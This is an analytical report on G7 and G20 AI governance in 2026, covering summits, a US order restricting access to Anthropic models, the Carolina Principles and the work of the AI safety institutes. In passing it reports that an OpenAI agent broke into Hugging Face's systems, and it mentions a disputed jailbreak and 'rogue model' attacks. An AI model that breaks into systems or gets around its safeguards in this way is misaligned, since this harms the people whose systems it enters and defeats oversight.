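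*G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) puts the members' average compliance with the Kananaskis commitments on AI, quantum and digital technology at 91 percent, and the United States' at 84 percent. These scores are high, but many of the commitments, such as publishing a toolkit or raising awareness of the reporting framework, were easy to keep. The G7 Research Group, for which Kirton writes, also scores only a selection of the commitments.

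### The ministers' declaration of May 2026

France put some of the risks back on the G7's agenda. The digital and technology ministers of the G7 (2026) met in Paris on 29 May and issued a declaration with four priorities: secure AI, openness and adoption by small firms, the digital sector's use of energy and other resources, and the safety of minors online.

#### Secure AI

The ministers recognised that malicious actors may misuse AI for cyberattacks and to develop "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". The G7 had named these dangers and nuclear ones in the Hiroshima code, but the ministers left out nuclear dangers without explanation. The ministers wanted governments to understand advanced AI and to take a "pro-innovation approach" to its risks.

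They agreed to take only modest action on these risks. They commended the OECD's revised reporting framework and promised to begin talks that would include members of the Network. They also planned for national experts to share methods of detecting AI-generated content. France hopes to use the results to improve its "Meta-detector", an open-source tool that combines several existing detectors. The declaration does not require developers to test their models or give governments access to them.

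#### Openness and adoption

Companies use "open" to describe anything from a model whose weights anyone can download to one whose code and training data are also public. The ministers thought this ambiguity could undermine trust and slow adoption, so they produced a common vocabulary for degrees of openness. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, helped them. The ministers acknowledged that openness may carry risks but mostly described its benefits for science, innovation and growth.

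The ministers and the OECD developed a questionnaire-like "readiness tool" that small businesses can use to assess their knowledge and their preparedness for AI. This closely continued Canada's work, and work on small businesses is the part of the G7's AI agenda that has changed least between presidencies.

#### Energy, and what the United States may have resisted

The ministers accepted that growing use of AI will put pressure on electricity grids and called for investment in "secure, reliable, durable, and affordable" energy. They also supported voluntary sharing of knowledge about making models and hardware more efficient.

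There seems to be no public account of what the United States resisted in the negotiations, and the declaration does not record objections. There are some clues in the wording, mostly in the energy section. France had prepared an overview of practices for using resources efficiently and another of voluntary initiatives to measure the energy that AI models need. The ministers "note" France's efforts on these, whereas they "welcome" or "commend" other work. In diplomatic texts, noting a document usually means that somebody was unwilling to endorse it. The energy section also has two stray closing square brackets, after "resilience" and "affordable". Negotiators put square brackets around wording they have not yet agreed, so these are probably left over from a disputed draft.

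The declaration does not mention climate change or emissions, and according to Kirton's count, the energy ministers' 2025 work plan on AI does not mention climate change either. The Trump administration is the most likely source of this reluctance, since the United States and the United Kingdom refused to support the Paris AI summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI in February 2025. This inference is uncertain because another government may have shared the American position, and because the ministers also only noted a French paper on AI agents, a subject with no obvious connection to climate policy.

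#### Minors

The ministers supported common principles for protecting children online. Their concerns covered chatbots as well as social media, and included manipulative simulated conversations and AI-generated sexual abuse material. France said it would begin discussions about a "scientific initiative" to evaluate the digital services that children use, but the ministers did not jointly commit to a scientific body on the subject.

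### The American order of 12 June

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, the United States gave the other members a much more urgent reason to talk about frontier models.

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI on 2 June. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order created a voluntary framework under which developers would give the US government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. The order explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. A week later, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a general-use version of its most capable type of model.

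On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The ban applied both inside and outside the United States, Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. Anthropic could not enforce it selectively on a shared cloud service, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. The measure was a Commerce Department directive, separate from the order of 2 June, although Kirton calls it an executive order signed by Trump.

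The administration cited national security. Both models were reputedly very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, also reports a disagreement over a possible "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards that adversaries might have used.

The order made no exception for allies and, on its face, covered even the staff of their governments' safety institutes. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on the way to the summit that the order showed the need to "build out and diversify". EU officials accepted that powerful models might justify restrictions but argued that these should not discriminate against trusted partners, according to Euronews (2026). The order was awkward for governments that had spent a year promoting the adoption of AI, much of it American, because it showed that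 Washington could cut off their access.

### The Evian summit

The leaders met in Evian from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, several delegations discussed a possible solution with American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in which the United States would exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites three diplomatic sources. One said that the partners could be countries or companies, and another confirmed that the delegations did not expect a statement on the idea.

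The White House made no commitment. An official said Trump's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and was still dealing with its security concerns about Anthropic's model, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*.

#### Lunch with the AI companies

On the last day, the leaders had a working lunch with 11 chief executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the heads of smaller companies from the other G7 countries, such as Mistral from France and Cohere from Canada. Kirton says it was the second time G7 leaders had held a formal summit session with business representatives, after a meeting with internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

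Mistral's Arthur Mensch told Politico that the participants did not address the order of 12 June "head-on", although it was the obvious subject (*West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*, 2026). They talked about mutual dependence in supply chains and, repeatedly, about China. Politico's account is the fullest because it spoke to or received readouts from five people who were there. However, executives who had just had lunch with their most important regulators had reason to describe the occasion as friendly.

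The main idea from the lunch was a set of common standards for developers of frontier models. Altman proposed an international forum to help establish global standards for evaluating and testing models. According to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026), he also told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* reported that an OpenAI official hoped standards would help secure continued access to frontier models. The companies therefore had a commercial interest in the proposal, because a foreign customer is unlikely to rely on a model that Washington may switch off.

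Carney compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, according to the same official. G20 leaders created that board after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate national financial authorities, and Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018. The comparison suggests a body run by public officials, which may not be what the companies had in mind. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) says their proposal would have companies share some oversight responsibilities with governments. It recommends that the G7 accept the offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and those standards are enforceable.

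Mensch had a different objection, that a common standard might in practice be an American one because most of the leading Western laboratories are American. He argued that a company or country could make itself "unassailable" abroad by "owning the standards and enforcing them". Mistral competes with the American companies and would suffer most from such an arrangement, but the order of 12 June had made such worries harder to dismiss.

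#### What the leaders adopted

News agencies' accounts of the result appear to conflict. Stargardter reported for Reuters that the leaders had made commitments on frontier AI in "a joint statement", but DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) reported that they "did not agree on a joint declaration".

Both are right. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, Macron (2026) listed nine statements that the leaders had adopted unanimously, on geopolitical issues, cancer, Ebola, international partnerships, critical minerals, economic growth, migrant smuggling, drug trafficking and the safety of minors online. None is devoted to AI, but Stargardter's description matches a paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). The G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026)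 is also relevant.

| Reported result | Where it comes from | Did all the leaders adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's opportunities and risks | Growth statement | Yes |
| Cyber expert group to share more information about frontier models | Growth statement | Yes |
| "Impartial evaluations and common standards" for AI | Call on minors | Only in connection with minors' safety |
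| A platform on which democracies would set common AI standards | Macron's press conference | Not in either text |
| Access to American models for "trusted partners" | Diplomats' accounts | No |

In the growth statement, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks, including those in the financial sector, and its implications for productivity and jobs. They are to do so with financial supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. This request is weaker than the one in Stargardter's summary, in which the leaders would have officials assess the effects of frontier models.

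The leaders also asked the G7 cyber expert group to "enhance information sharing and identify best practices", as appropriate, in light of recent developments in frontier models. In this group, finance ministries, central banks and regulators work on cybersecurity in the financial sector. The leaders also encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and the relevant institutions in existing G7 groups. They set no deadline for any of this and did not ask for a report.

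Finance was a sensible place to start, since experts feared that criminals could use a model like Mythos to attack banks. But Anthropic had not yet made Mythos available to any European bank, according to Rose and colleagues. So the group's European members had less first-hand experience to share than the Americans.

The leaders did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process in their Evian texts, as Tanner and colleagues point out, although the OECD had launched the new version of its reporting framework less than three weeks earlier. The leaders also gave the safety institutes no task in either the growth statement or the call on minors.

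#### "Impartial evaluations and common standards"

The Evian summit was less ambitious than one phrase from it suggests. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) says the leaders all agreed on data sharing and on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. If they had agreed to this for frontier models in general, it would have been the G7's most important decision on AI since the Hiroshima code, and close to a mandate for the work of AI safety institutes.

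The words Bitter quotes come from the call on minors, but Bitter leaves out the end of the sentence. The leaders wrote that scientific knowledge and policymaking benefit from these things in order "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". They then promised to work with others to support such research and evaluations. They therefore committed to supporting research on how AI affects children, but not tests for cyberattack or weapons capabilities.

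The call is limited to that subject, but it is more specific than the growth statement. The leaders want chatbot providers to build in default safety settings for children, parental controls and age checks. They also asked ministers to assess progress by the end of 2026, but set no such deadline for the work on frontier models.

#### Macron's platform

At the closing press conference, Macron said "a number of democracies" would build a platform over the following months to set common AI standards and share what they learn about the effects on security. Ministers were to finalise the work in September, two months before the Paris Call on AI. Macron said there was broad consensus on the need for international cooperation.

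The participants' accounts partly support the claim of consensus. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also spoke of leaders and executives "coalescing" around a forum. But neither the growth statement nor the call on minors mentions the platform, and it is unclear whether "a number of democracies" includes the United States. An informal agreement over lunch is easier to reach and to drop than a text that eight delegations have to approve line by line.

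### What became of the "trusted partners"

Macron predicted at the summit that the allies would make progress on access within weeks, and argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might cut it off at any moment. The administration let Anthropic restore the two models on 1 July. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* attributes this to weeks of negotiations between the company and the government. The allies' complaints may have helped, but nobody has shown that they did.

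The exemption the allies had discussed at dinner does not seem to have become a G7 scheme. Washington was already using the term "trusted partner". According to RUSI, under the executive order of 2 June the US government would see a new model before any other trusted partner did. Over the summer, the administration developed this into its own programme. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen which organisations could use their most powerful cybersecurity models early. In July, The Next Web reported that these lists would now need the government's explicit approval, but a White House official said that participation was voluntary and that the government did not approve releases.

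The programme thus gave Washington more control over access, although the allies had wanted assurance that they would keep their access. In early July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners "only in some cases". The EU and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. They were therefore cooperating with the United States on the inputs to AI while unsure of their access to the best models.

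The White House presented its finished framework to companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who the trusted partners were and whether they included foreign governments. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) found that much of the American industry did not know either. By September, companies were eager to join, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

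The framework was still secret in October, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders could not determine whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all. If it does restrict such sharing, it could affect the safety institutes of America's allies as well as their banks and companies, since the institutes rely on developers for early access to closed models.

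## What has the G20 agreed on AI, and why did its direction change in 2026?

The G20 has published texts on AI since 2019, all of them voluntary. Under the Indian, Brazilian and South African presidencies, the group focused mostly on helping poorer countries share in AI's benefits. In September 2026, under the American presidency, its ministers agreed to promote AI adoption, rely on existing regulation where possible and make new rules only to fill gaps. The ministers' texts do not rule out new AI regulators or rules, although several news reports described them as an agreement not to create any.

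### Principles taken from the OECD

The G20's work on AI began under Japan's presidency in 2019. Trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June and set out the G20 AI Principles, which the leaders endorsed in Osaka at the end of the month. The ministers drew them from a recommendation that the OECD had adopted in May, according to Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles*. The principles cover five subjects:

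- growth that benefits everyone, sustainability and well-being
- fairness and respect for human values
- openness about how AI systems work and reach their results
- systems that are robust, secure and safe
- accountability.

The ministers added guidelines for governments on research, investment, capacity building and international cooperation. Using the OECD's text saved them a long negotiation, and it meant that China, India and Russia endorsed principles that the OECD's members had adopted without them. But the principles are so general that a government can support them without changing any of its laws. The ministers adopted them more than three years before ChatGPT's release, and did not say how to test a model or who should do it.

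### The turn to development and access

India chaired the G20 in 2023. At the New Delhi summit, leaders reaffirmed the 2019 principles and promised a "pro-innovation" approach to governing AI that would also take account of its risks. The G20 was using this phrase, which sounds like the Trump administration's, three years before Chapel Hill. The G20 Research Group later gave all 20 members, from China to the EU, full marks for complying with the AI commitment it assessed. The commitment was probably undemanding, since governments with such different AI policies were all judged to have met it.

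The Research Group also notes that leaders and digital ministers had been trying since Osaka to address the uneven distribution of AI capabilities. Brazil gave this more prominence in 2024. When the digital economy ministers met in Maceió that September, one of the four priorities in their declaration was AI for inclusive sustainable development and reducing inequality.

South Africa went further in 2025 and set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development. The task force met in Cape Town on 30 September, and the meeting resulted in a chair's statement rather than a ministerial declaration. The Japanese government has published a translation, the G20's *持続可能な開発のための人工知能、データガバナンス及びイノベーションに関するタスクフォース議長声明* (2025). According to the chair, the meeting stressed that every country needs to take a meaningful part in building a fair, inclusive, safe and trustworthy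 global AI environment. It also supported risk-based, pro-innovation and development-oriented policies, and welcomed two UN General Assembly resolutions on AI.

The Cape Town meeting also affirmed that states have the right to develop, use and regulate AI, subject to international law. National sovereignty became a prominent theme in the American texts a year later, but developing countries had their own reasons to want it. Many of them buy AI systems from abroad and do not want foreign governments or companies to set their rules.

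G20 leaders met in Johannesburg on 22 and 23 November 2025 for the first G20 summit in Africa, but the United States stayed away (IISD, 2025). The leaders who attended still adopted a declaration, in which they treated AI mainly as a matter of development and fair access. The Council on Foreign Relations (2025) argued that its adoption confirmed that a member does not gain a veto by excluding itself. When the United States took over the presidency eight days after the summit, it had not joined the leaders' most recent text on AI.

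### What changed when the United States took over

The American presidency set different priorities. The US Department of State listed three themes, starting with "limiting regulatory burdens" to increase prosperity, followed by energy supplies and new technologies. A Treasury spokesman said that "a back-to-basics approach at the G20 is long overdue" (Taipei Times, 2025). The US kept the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank on the guest list but planned to leave out UN organisations, which had been prominent in the South African text on AI.

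The administration also had commercial reasons. Reuters, in a story carried by Geo News, *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026), noted that the American position largely matched that of the biggest AI companies, nearly all of which are American. Meanwhile, Chinese open-weight models were gaining users in the United States. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said this had made the administration more eager to keep other countries "within the American tech ecosystem".

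There is little evidence that the other members had changed their minds about AI since Johannesburg. Before the US took over the G20 presidency, one delegate told the Taipei Times that countries could at worst "lay low" and resume their work afterwards. A government that thinks this way has little reason to fight over a voluntary text.

### What the ministers agreed at Chapel Hill

The G20's science, technology and trade ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, hosted the meeting. Unusually for a meeting of governments, the speakers included the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceX and Google DeepMind.

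The ministers of the G20 (2026) adopted a statement in six parts, which they call pillars.

| Pillar | What the ministers agreed |
|---|---|
| 1. Policy frameworks | Draw on the Carolina Principles in making national policy |
| 2. Public services | Pilot uses of AI, measure the results and expand what works |
| 3. Workforce | Support training, apprenticeships and AI education |
| 4. Intellectual property | Study how existing law applies to AI, and leave copyright questions to each member's legal processes |
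| 5. Standards | Use AI to compare countries' standards, and promote access to AI models |
| 6. Supply chains | Diversify supply, share information voluntarily and address unnecessary trade barriers |

The ministers acknowledged the 2019 principles, so the United States either did not ask its partners to disown the earlier work or did not succeed. They also kept some of the language of the previous three presidencies, referring to "different levels of development" and promising support for developing countries that want to build up their intellectual property systems. But they did not mention the UN, whose resolutions the Cape Town meeting had welcomed.

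Safety has also almost disappeared from the ministers' statement. The word appears only once, in a passage about using AI to compare test data and avoid duplicate testing in trade. The ministers repeatedly called for AI that is "secure and trustworthy", much as the G7 leaders had done at Kananaskis. None of the six pillars deals with dangerous capabilities, although news coverage over two days around the meeting mentioned that an OpenAI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

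#### "Advance measurement science for AI"

The last sentence of the fifth pillar comes closest to the safety institutes' work. In it, the ministers encouraged all members to promote access to secure and trustworthy models to support innovation, "advance measurement science for AI", and work together more on using the technology.

Measurement science is the study of how to test something reliably, and the Network now has it in its name. In this sentence, the ministers may have been encouraging members to do three separate things, one of which is to improve measurement. Or they may have wanted members to promote access to models partly so that researchers could measure them better, which would be more useful to the institutes because they depend on developers for access. Either way, the ministers only encouraged members to act. They did not mention the institutes or the Network, provide any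 money or say what anyone should measure.

Just before this, the ministers affirmed that consumers "will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through competition. Consumer choice is a reasonable way to select a chatbot for writing emails, but it works less well for risks that fall mostly on people other than the customer, such as a model helping with cyberattacks.

### The Carolina Principles, clause by clause

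The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* is a separate four-page document with 24 clauses under three headings. It covers emerging technologies in general and does not contain the term "artificial intelligence". Every list begins with "We aim to", and the ministers wanted governments to apply the principles flexibly, according to their own laws and circumstances. According to Gökkoyun (2026), *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*, a report for the Turkish agency Anadolu, Kratsios told the meeting that adopting the principles did not mean harmonising legal systems or standardising regulators.

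#### Research

The first principle has seven clauses and is the least controversial. Governments should:

1. fund basic research in ways that attract private investment
2. combine public, private and venture capital at every stage from the laboratory to the market
3. support the infrastructure that researchers need for experiments and testing
4. simplify the paperwork for research grants
5. consult companies and universities about research priorities
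6. help turn publicly funded research into products
7. preserve and share what researchers learned from projects that were discontinued.

#### Testing and commercialisation

Several of the second principle's eight clauses are about testing. The first clause supports regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets companies try a product under supervision with some of the usual rules suspended. The second favours paying for results where ordinary funding does not produce the breakthroughs governments want. Under the third, governments should support places for testing technologies in real conditions and bring in voluntary, industry-led standards early. Under the fourth, they should use data from these trials to write or revise regulations.

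The fifth clause calls for faster permits for pilot projects, on the grounds that a supervised trial carries less risk. The last three, which are about finding customers, call for governments to give early adopters clear guidelines, buy new technologies themselves, and put researchers in touch with companies.

The tests in this part are mainly meant to establish whether a technology works well enough to use. They differ from a safety institute's tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. But the fourth clause is broad enough to include evidence of danger, and a government could cite it to justify a rule based on test results.

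#### Regulation

The nine clauses of the third principle attracted most of the attention.

1. Governments should apply existing sector-specific rules to new technologies "where appropriate". A medical regulator, for example, would oversee AI in medical devices.
2. They should focus any new regulation on "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address, and should fill gaps without duplicating existing protections.
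3. They should rely on existing law where possible, and give regulators flexibility where it does not fit neatly. Once regulators have chosen an approach, it should stay clear and predictable.
4. They should promote standards that specify an outcome and leave companies to choose how to achieve it.
5. They should update rules that no longer suit the technology.
6. They should consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" when they evaluate regulation.
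7. They should support secure and interoperable infrastructure.
8. They should build public trust through education and training.
9. They should promote voluntary international cooperation and the sharing of knowledge and technology.

The second clause limits new regulation, but how much depends on what a government considers novel. Kratsios's example was commercial drones, which needed new rules because the existing aviation rules were not designed for large-scale drone delivery, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). A government could easily make a similar argument for frontier models, because a general-purpose model does not belong to any one sector and most sectoral laws were not written for software that can find and exploit weaknesses in other software. The EU could also make this argument for its AI Act.

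The sixth clause is more one-sided. Delay can do harm, for instance when patients wait for a treatment that works, and regulators can overlook that harm because nobody sees the missed benefits. But the ministers did not include a matching clause on the harm from adopting a technology too early. They came closest in the fourth clause, where they wrote that a "balance of risk considerations and opportunities" should inform standards.

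### The AI Prosperity Compact

The ministers also produced two documents about workers. The AI Prosperity Objectives (G20, 2026) set out nine aims, mostly about training. They include AI credentials, apprenticeships, lessons for pupils and teachers, retraining throughout working life, and research placements that give students access to powerful computers. Some training programmes might come with a commitment to hire those who complete them. The eighth aim encourages governments to share information voluntarily about how AI is changing occupations, which could be useful if they collect comparable data.

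The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) is a three-paragraph pledge with a blank for the name of a company or institution. The signatory supports the objectives and promises to invest in training "on a voluntary basis". The pledge does not specify an amount, a number of workers or a date, and does not require the signatory to report what it has done. The G7's Hiroshima code is also voluntary, but companies that take part in its reporting framework have to publish their answers to a questionnaire.

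### Did the G20 rule out new AI bodies?

Before the meeting, a White House official told Reuters that the United States would press members not to set up new regulatory organisations to oversee AI development. The official did not say whether this meant national regulators, international ones or both. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026) took it to include international bodies and considered the approach shrewd, because a government that blocks a new regulator does not have to argue about its rules.

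Much of the later coverage suggested that Washington had got what it wanted, but four reports claimed more than the ministers had agreed. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, a Bloomberg story, was the most explicit about new bodies, and TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) put the claim about new regulators in its headline. Rozen and Whittington's Reuters report and Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* focused on new rules.

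| Report | What it said the G20 wanted | What the ministers wrote |
|---|---|---|
| The Star | No new regulatory bodies for AI | Nothing on new bodies; apply existing sector rules "where appropriate" |
| TechRepublic | Rules for demonstrated harms, not hypothetical risks | Nothing on this distinction |
| Rozen and Whittington | No entirely new AI regulations | New regulation should focus on gaps in existing law |
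| Jiji Press | No regulations that hinder innovation | "Outdated or inflexible" regulation can unintentionally restrict innovation |

Neither the statement nor the Carolina Principles contains a clause against new national or international AI bodies. The reporters probably had in mind the preference for existing sector rules, which does make a new regulator less likely. But a government can apply existing rules in most sectors and still create a body for the cases they do not cover. The distinction between demonstrated and hypothetical harm seems to come from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who urged governments at the meeting to "regulate practical and actual harm".

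Both documents contain the passage that might most hinder an international body. The ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, though members could still take part in talks with other countries. A government opposed to an international regulator could quote this, but the argument would be weak because governments often set up international bodies voluntarily and regard doing so as an exercise of their sovereignty.

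No public account of the negotiations explains why the American demand does not appear in the texts. Other members may have rejected it, or the official may have been describing the administration's general message, since the principles seem to have been ready before the ministers met. Kratsios said at the opening that the G20's innovation working group had finalised the principles within a few months. That afternoon he told reporters that China had signed, but did not give them a copy. Some early coverage therefore relied on American officials' descriptions of a document that reporters had not seen.

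The difference matters because G20 texts have an effect mainly when governments cite them at home. The texts contain no advice against setting up an AI safety institute, but opponents of an institute may well claim that they do.

### Why the members agreed

#### The United States

Lutnick called the statement "a historic moment of unity" that would give entrepreneurs the confidence to invest, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). He also told reporters that governments sometimes stay out of a consensus to make a point, but that this time they had kept to the topics under discussion.

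Kratsios saw the main benefit as a general method for handling new technologies, and argued that governments should not approach each one as if it were "a first-of-its-kind policy problem", because research, commercialisation and adoption raise similar questions each time. This is sensible advice for many technologies, but some do raise new problems. The administration had itself treated AI as a special case in June, when it cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models within days of their release.

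The "all 20 countries" that Lutnick said had agreed were not the whole G20, which has 21 members. The United States had disinvited South Africa, which had led the group's work on AI the year before. The ministers described themselves as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill", which avoids the question of who was missing.

#### The European Union and Canada

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, was more cautious. She told Bloomberg that the EU was eager to boost innovation, but that governments needed to coordinate closely on the new threats AI was creating, including recent attacks by rogue models. "It's not easy to agree among so many different countries," she said.

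The EU gave up little by agreeing. Its AI Act and AI Office were already in place, and the ministers qualified many of their commitments with phrases such as "consistent with applicable legal frameworks". The Next Web had warned that a G20 consensus against international oversight would make European enforcement look like an outlier. The final text is too mild to have much of that effect, although the American government could still use the headlines in its campaign against European digital rules.

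Canada had said its delegation would argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety". The ministers included trust but not safety in the principles. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis asked them by video to set up safety tests for AI systems, but they did not adopt his proposal.

#### China

The Chinese government does not appear to have explained why it agreed, and its embassy in Washington did not immediately answer Reuters's questions about the principles. At the meeting, Chinese officials emphasized different goals from the Americans. Science minister Yin Hejun spoke of building AI capabilities worldwide and narrowing the digital divide, according to Eastmoney's *科技部部长阴和俊率团赴美国出席2026年二十国集团创新部长级会议* (2026). Jiang Chenghua, a vice-minister of commerce, wanted AI standards set mainly through the UN and promoted open-source models, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026).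 Jiang also recalled Xi Jinping's wish for a global governance framework with broad support.

TechRepublic argues that China was being tactical, because both superpowers benefit from weak external limits while they compete over open-weight models. The article cites no source for this explanation, which fits poorly with China's repeated calls for global rules. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi again said that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", as Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported.

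China may have had simpler reasons to accept the texts. They do not oblige it to do anything, they stress sovereignty and domestic technological capabilities, and they do not exclude a role for the UN. The encouragement to promote access to AI models may have appealed to Beijing, since in the same week a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television criticised Anthropic for withholding its most powerful models from China. Xi was also due to visit Trump in Washington a few weeks later, which gave both governments a reason to avoid a quarrel.

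Politeness alone does not explain it, however, because China was willing to object elsewhere that week.

### What the finance ministers wrote

The finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 (2026) met in Asheville, also in North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September. The meeting produced a chair's statement, which, according to a footnote, all members present except China agreed to. China objected to one paragraph on wars and energy trade, two on trade imbalances and one on debt, but not to any of the passages on AI.

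Those passages are mostly about growth. The statement describes AI as a general-purpose technology that could have "profound effects on the global economy", and says that countries that embrace it responsibly will probably set the pace of growth. It welcomes investment in AI and computing but recognises the need to address risks, including those to the financial sector.

It also states that central banks aim to "rigorously distinguish gains in productive capacity from changes in demand". If AI lets an economy produce more, the economy can grow faster without much inflation. If companies are mainly spending more on data centres, the extra demand may push up prices instead. The two can look alike in the growth figures for a while, but a central bank would want to respond to them differently.

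Existing bodies are doing the more practical work. The Financial Stability Board is finishing a paper on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly, and the statement supports the Financial Action Task Force's focus on fraud, including fraudsters' use of AI. The board's chair told the ministers that week that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability, according to The Next Web. The statement, by contrast, mentions cybersecurity and AI together only as an opportunity to use AI to "strengthen cyber resilience".

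The US government opposed new organisations to oversee AI but was content for an existing one, which the G20 had created after an earlier crisis, to work on AI in banks. This is consistent with the Carolina Principles, since financial regulators are sector-specific. It doesn't settle who would do similar work on models whose dangers aren't confined to one sector.

### What to expect from Miami

The leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump National Doral, a golf resort near Miami that the president's family owns. Ceballos (2026), in *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, reported that local experts expected AI to be a major topic. The hosts plan to present the Carolina Principles to the leaders for formal adoption. Adoption would give the principles more political weight but would not make them binding.

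The official themes have changed little since the start of the year. The cover of Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a collection of essays by leaders, lists them as growth, affordable energy and innovation through technology, which now includes "super intelligence". Xi's essay is titled "We need just, equitable artificial intelligence governance".

The United States and China still disagreed sharply about global rules in November, when Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump lehnt globale KI-Regulierung ab* (2026). An agreement much stronger than the Chapel Hill text is therefore unlikely, and there may also be little time to discuss one. In July, diplomatic sources told the South China Morning Post that the United States had hollowed out the G20's agenda and saw the Miami summit as a backdrop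 for a meeting between Trump and Xi (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*).

The leaders' sherpas meet for the last time from 10 to 12 December to resolve remaining disagreements, according to The Miami Focal's *Doral Prepares for Final Sherpa Meeting Ahead of G20 Leaders' Summit* (2026). If they fail, the United States can issue a chair's statement, as it did after the finance ministers' meetings in April and September. A declaration could still include the sentence opposing new AI bodies, which the ministers left out, but the EU and the United Kingdom, which takes over the presidency next, would have to agree, and each has such a body.

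## What have the safety institutes done together?

The AI safety institutes' joint work is more technical than anything the G7 or the G20 has agreed, and it gets far less attention. Since November 2024, members of the Network have published three joint testing exercises, a short list of points they agree on, and a guide for organisations that test AI models. Nearly all of this work is about how to test a model well, with much less about how dangerous any particular model is.

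### From Seoul to San Francisco

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the Network in May 2024 at the AI summit in Seoul, where governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Germany and Italy signed the statement, which made them potential members, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper by the think tank CSIS. Neither was among the ten members that met for the first time in San Francisco that November.

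The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the San Francisco meeting, and the United States became the Network's first chair. Members prioritized AI-generated content, testing foundation models (large general-purpose models) and risk assessment, as reported in DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. Delegates also pledged $11 million for research on protecting people from fraud and from deepfakes made without their consent, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

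The start was awkwardly timed because Donald Trump had won the US presidential election two weeks earlier, and nobody knew whether the American institute would survive. In *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, Hersey (2024) raised a second concern, that Britain seemed to be moving away from requiring developers to hand over their models for testing.

### The three exercises

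| Exercise | Results published | Who took part | Models | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore, with advice from other members | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading, and performance in 14 languages |
| Multilingual | February and July 2025 | Nine members, without the US | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages |
| Agents | July 2025 | Nine members, without the US | Not named | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; cybersecurity |

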